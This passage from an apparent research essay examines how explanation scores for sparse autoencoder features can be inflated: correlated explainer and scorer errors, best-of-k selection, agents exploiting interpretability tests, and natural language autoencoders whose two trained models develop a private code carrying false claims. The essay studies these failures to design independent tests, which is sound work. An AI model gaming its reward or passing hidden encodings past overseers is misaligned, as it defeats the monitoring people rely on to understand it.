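| Nothing, but one model family both explains and scores | Both models make the same mistakes | Inferred from other tasks |
| Which explanations researchers keep or train on | Explanations suit the scorer better than they suit people | Small inflation measured; false wording demonstrated in a related method that also trains the scorer |
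| Which dictionary or settings researchers keep | The winner was lucky or suits the scorer's preferences | Calculated for luck, inferred for preferences |
| The features themselves | Features change until they fit their explanations | Inferred |

### One model family in both roles

Wang and colleagues note that SAEBench uses the same model as explainer and scorer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses GPT-4 to explain and GPT-3.5 to simulate, both from OpenAI. If the explainer uses a vague phrase in an idiosyncratic way, a related scorer may interpret it the same way, and the score will be higher than a person's predictions would justify.

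Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Adding judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for n equally correlated judges, the number of independent judges that would give the same information is

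n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches their estimate. The dependence was even stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers.

A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the commercial model that Chen used as a simulator, and found that the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

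These studies didn't test predictions of feature activity, so the harm to explanation scores is an inference. Shared errors would change a ranking only if they favoured some dictionaries over others. Researchers can look for this by switching to a scorer from outside the family. *C²R* (2026), which adds a consistency term to SAE training, compared GPT-5-mini's scores with GPT-5's and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each method. Its comparison with people is a more independent check and gave a correlation of 0.74.

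### Explanations chosen by score

Researchers often have an explainer write several descriptions of a feature and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-k selection. Choi and colleagues used it repeatedly, so that their scorer and explainer each learned from the other's results:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote several descriptions of each neuron, and a small Llama model learned to predict real activations from randomly chosen ones.
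2. This simulator picked the best descriptions of 2,000 further neurons, and a second simulator learned from those.
3. The second simulator picked the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and GPT-4o mini learned to write descriptions like the winners.
4. The retrained GPT-4o mini wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron in the subject model, and the simulator chose which to publish.

The average score of the best description rose as a power law in k, quickly at first. Some of this gain is luck, because a description can happen to suit the passages used for selection. To measure this, Choi and colleagues rescored the chosen descriptions of 100 neurons on new passages, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. They used new passages for their comparison with human descriptions, but most of their other scores come from the selection passages and are probably slightly too high.

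Scoring on new passages doesn't remove the simulator's biases. The scorer without this training also gave the automated descriptions higher scores than the human ones on 65 of 100 neurons, compared with 75 for the trained scorer. Puri and colleagues found that high-scoring descriptions from this kind of explainer did little better on other measures, and overfitting to the simulator may be one reason.

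These preferences can also spread to later explainers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers on the descriptions with the highest simulated correlation, using a simulator built in the same way. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains on filtered explanations from Neuronpedia. The new explainers may learn to leave out whatever the original explanations leave out, such as weak activations.

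Selecting from more attempts can raise the score while true quality falls. In another field, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a learned verifier to select the best of N answers. The verifier's score kept rising with N, but true quality peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. With a verifier that ran the answers as code, quality rose steadily to 0.83. Best-of-25 is much weaker selection, but Parkhamchuk and Payne's score-maximizing agent could make more attempts, which would give researchers more reason to check for this pattern.

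### An explainer trained on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the subject model's real activations as the reward, so no scorer has to predict them. The explainer takes a feature's direction vector as input and is first trained on Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes several candidate explanations for each feature. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the highest feature activation from any of these texts. In two rounds of training, the explainer learns to prefer the best candidate over a plausible but clearly worse one.

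The evaluation used features that the explainer hadn't seen. The table compares the explainer with the best of four alternatives in two layers of each subject model. The trigger test measures whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature, which is similar to what the reward measures. The output test is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of a feature's effects, on which guessing would score 33%.

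| Subject model and layer | Trigger test, SAEExplainer (%) | Trigger test, best alternative (%) | Output test, SAEExplainer (%) | Output test, best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first | 46.1 | 40.0 | 71.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, second | 54.5 | 49.4 | 72.3 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 58.4 | 55.7 | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 52.3 | 49.7 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, first | 53.6 | 44.4 | 67.7 | 64.0 |
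| Gemma-2-27B, second | 26.6 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 40.0 |

SAEExplainer was trained to do well on the trigger test, so its lead there is weak evidence that its explanations are better. Its results on the output test, where it came first in five of the six rows, are stronger evidence because the reward didn't include that test. Part of that lead may come from giving SAEExplainer the direction vector, which determines what the feature writes, while Neuronpedia's explainers work from activating text.

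Another weakness of the reward is that it counts only the strongest activation, so an explanation that names one reliable trigger gets the full reward even if it omits everything else the feature responds to. For the feature about the programming language Dart, a text written from the explanation reached an activation of 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6. The explanation is evidently useful for writing text that strongly activates the feature, but the reward doesn't measure whether it covers the feature's ordinary activity.

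### Explainers and scorers trained together

The clearest evidence of harm comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a related method developed at Anthropic. In an NLA, a *verbaliser* writes an English description of a single activation vector and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into a vector, without using a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and how its reconstruction error determines the verbaliser's reward. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its original writing style, but the reward does not require each claim to be true.

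Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested NLAs on templated stories and marketplace descriptions, so he knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. He changed one claim at a time in the verbaliser's text and called the claim "grounded", meaning that the reconstructor relied on it, if the change worsened the reconstruction by more than a set threshold.

In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor relied on some false claims. In one case, the verbaliser described a fact that hadn't yet appeared in the text, so the activation couldn't have contained it. The wording was still useful because the two models had developed a private code, in which a false phrase conveyed something else about the vector.

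Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been exposed to the pair's outputs. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. A reconstructor that was just worse would have lost the true claims too. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown the same kind of problem. When one model selects the important parts of an input and another learns to predict from the selection, the selection itself can encode the prediction. For instance, the first model could select the opening word for one answer and the last word for the other.

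A large public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance, but Dingeto found that only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions were grounded. He considers this a lower bound because his test isn't very sensitive. The descriptions mostly conveyed the general topic, which was enough for a high score. When he trained verbalisers to make more grounded claims, the reward rose, but grounding did not improve on an independent check. The verbalisers had mainly restructured their sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

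*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how the choice of alternatives can hide such errors. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims. Detection with random negatives has the same weakness, since the scorer has to reject mostly unrelated material.

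Training on the reward also brings real improvements. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, although longer training could lower scores on some tests of whether NLAs reveal what a model knows or has made up. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that standard training makes explanations better at predicting the model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details.

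SAE explanation scores usually come from a ready-made scorer that doesn't learn from the explainer, so the two are much less likely to develop a private code. Choi and colleagues did train both models, but they did so in alternating stages and later checked the results with an untrained scorer. The NLA results therefore demonstrate a failure of joint training, but only suggest a possible problem with ordinary explanation scores.

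### Dictionaries and settings chosen by score

Selection can mislead even if nobody trains on the score. Suppose a researcher trains ten dictionaries that are equally good, and the noise in each average score has a standard deviation of 0.02. That is roughly the noise from scoring 50 features if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's expected advantage is

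1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

The advantage is entirely luck and would vanish on average if the researcher scored the winner again on new features and passages. Without rescoring, the winner would beat an equally good eleventh dictionary ten times out of eleven. Chanin measured noise of 0.004 for 1,000 features, which would inflate the winner's score by only about 0.006 on average. Scoring more features therefore removes most of this problem.

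Rescoring the dictionaries with the same scorer averages out the noise but doesn't remove the scorer's preferences. Suppose the scores of ten dictionaries vary because of real differences in meaning, the scorer's preferences and noise, and that these are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The total standard deviation is 0.02 × √3, or about 0.035, and the highest-scoring dictionary's expected lead over the average is 0.053. On average, one third of this lead (0.018) is a real gain in meaning, one third is the scorer's preference and one third is noise. Rescoring with the same scorer would still show an expected lead of 0.036, only half of which is real.

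Researchers use explanation scores to compare settings. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different penalties on overlapping directions and uses Llama 3.1 8B for all the evaluation. A researcher who adopts the setting with the best scores can't then cite those scores as independent support for it, though the comparison itself isn't circular.

Automated searches can try many more options. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents designed statistical models to do well on interpretability tests judged by a language model. Some of the designs scored much lower on new tests, possibly because they had exploited the original ones. Among the remaining designs, scores on the original and new tests had a correlation of 0.65. In *Pando* (2026), an agent tried 78 versions of an interpretability tool and checked improvements on new scenarios. Most of the gains had overlapping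 confidence intervals. Neither search involved SAE features, but both show why the final test needs material that the search didn't use.

### Features optimised directly on the score

Bills and colleagues' 2023 procedure, *direction finding*, changes the feature itself to raise its explanation score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it starts from a random direction v in a layer's activation space and alternates between two steps. GPT-4 first explains the direction and simulates its activations from the explanation. The procedure then adjusts v to increase the correlation between its real and simulated activations.

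The second step is possible because the simulated activations p stay fixed while v changes. The direction's activation on a token with activation vector x is v · x, so the correlation is a smooth function of v that has a gradient. For fixed p, the best direction is proportional to

C⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors and c lists the covariance of each entry with p. This is the solution of an ordinary linear regression. The step therefore moves v toward the linear probe that best predicts what the explanation says. If the explanation is "text about dogs", it looks for the direction that best indicates text about dogs, however little the random starting direction had to do with them.

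In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. About 98.5% of neurons scored below the directions' average. The layer therefore contains directions that GPT-4 can describe and simulate well, so the neurons' low scores aren't due only to a weak explainer or simulator. The result is also good evidence that single neurons are the wrong units to explain.

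The rise in scores doesn't show that a high score identifies a meaningful feature, because the procedure adjusted each direction until its explanation fitted. Any property that a linear probe can read from the activations would be enough for a high score, whether or not the model uses it. A randomised model would be a useful control. Direction finding would probably produce high-scoring directions there too, since words remain easy to identify in such models, but this is a prediction. A dictionary also has to account for most of what the layer represents, which a few good directions don't do.

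Fitting a direction v can produce a correlation even with random predictions. If v has d entries and is fitted to N independent tokens, the correlation will be about √(d/N). With 1,000 entries and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.32, but it would fall to about zero on new text. Any score for an optimised direction therefore has to be computed on text that was not used in the fitting.

Recent SAE methods that build meaning into training mostly use labels instead of explanation scores. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves six features for six known relations and adds a loss term that rewards activation of the correct feature. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains SAEs to match known pairings of words and grammatical positions, then measures how well the features match those pairings. These SAEs do better than ordinary TopK SAEs, a result the paper rightly calls expected. Testing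 whether supervision makes features more meaningful in general would require concepts absent from training. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a sparse encoder together with a language model that reads its output. This partly resembles NLAs, so replacing the trained reader with an independent one would be a sensible check.

None of these three methods trains an SAE on explanation scores, though direction finding shows how someone could. Doing so would probably produce a dictionary with more features that are easy to predict, such as those for single words. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to explain their own behaviour, illustrates how predictability and usefulness can differ with a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This policy is easy to predict but isn't a good one. McCann argues that optimising detection scores will produce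 generic explanations whether or not those explanations identify features, though he hasn't tested this on automated explanations.

### What an independent test requires

Selecting on a measure is harmless if the final test is independent. Machine learning researchers routinely choose settings on one set of data and report results on another, and this is not generally considered circular. Explanation scores contain some information about meaning, so selecting on them may well improve a dictionary. In the example with three equal sources of variation, the winner really was better by 0.018, a gain that would be lost without selection.

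The final test needs a different scorer, preferably from another developer and not trained on the first scorer's outputs. This only reduces the shared bias, because the scorers' errors are correlated. Dingeto also trained his independent reconstructor on text with different sentence structures and word order, which showed that the private codes weren't just a shared style.

It also needs new features and new text. The explainer must not have seen the test passages, but delphi's overlapping samples break this separation. Researchers choosing between training methods should also retrain the winner, because the original may have been a lucky run. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) contains a detailed plan of this kind for AI agents that search for better SAE designs. The agents never see the evaluation labels or the raw text, and every selected SAE is trained from scratch for the final evaluation.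 The search relies mainly on reconstruction, sparsity and stability, but the same precautions would work for explanation scores.

If this kind of test is itself flawed, new data and a new scorer won't reveal the flaw, so the final evaluation should include another criterion. *The Agentic Scientist* adds sparse probing and targeted edits that the search didn't use. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features of image SAEs to human-labelled concepts, then checked the matches using pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. They found that larger dictionaries can do worse on these pairs, whereas explanation scores in SAEBench generally rose with dictionary size. The two results come from different kinds of model, but they show how a second criterion could provide evidence against a choice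 based on explanation scores.

The causal test that Bills and colleagues proposed is only partly independent. It replaces a neuron's activations with simulated ones and calculates

1 − D_sim / D_mean

where D_sim is the resulting change in the model's output and D_mean is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. This tests effects instead of correlations, but the values still come from the same simulator, so its misreadings of an explanation would carry over.

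Finally, researchers should disclose how they chose their settings, including how many dictionaries they tried, which scores they looked at and what they discarded. Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist doesn't cover this. With noise of 0.02, luck is expected to inflate the best score by 0.03 among ten dictionaries and by 0.05 among 100, so readers can't correct for it without knowing how many were tried. Developers who publish SAEs should also report whether explanation scores influenced the choice of L0 or checkpoint, because other researchers may use those SAEs to test whether sparsity produces meaningful features.
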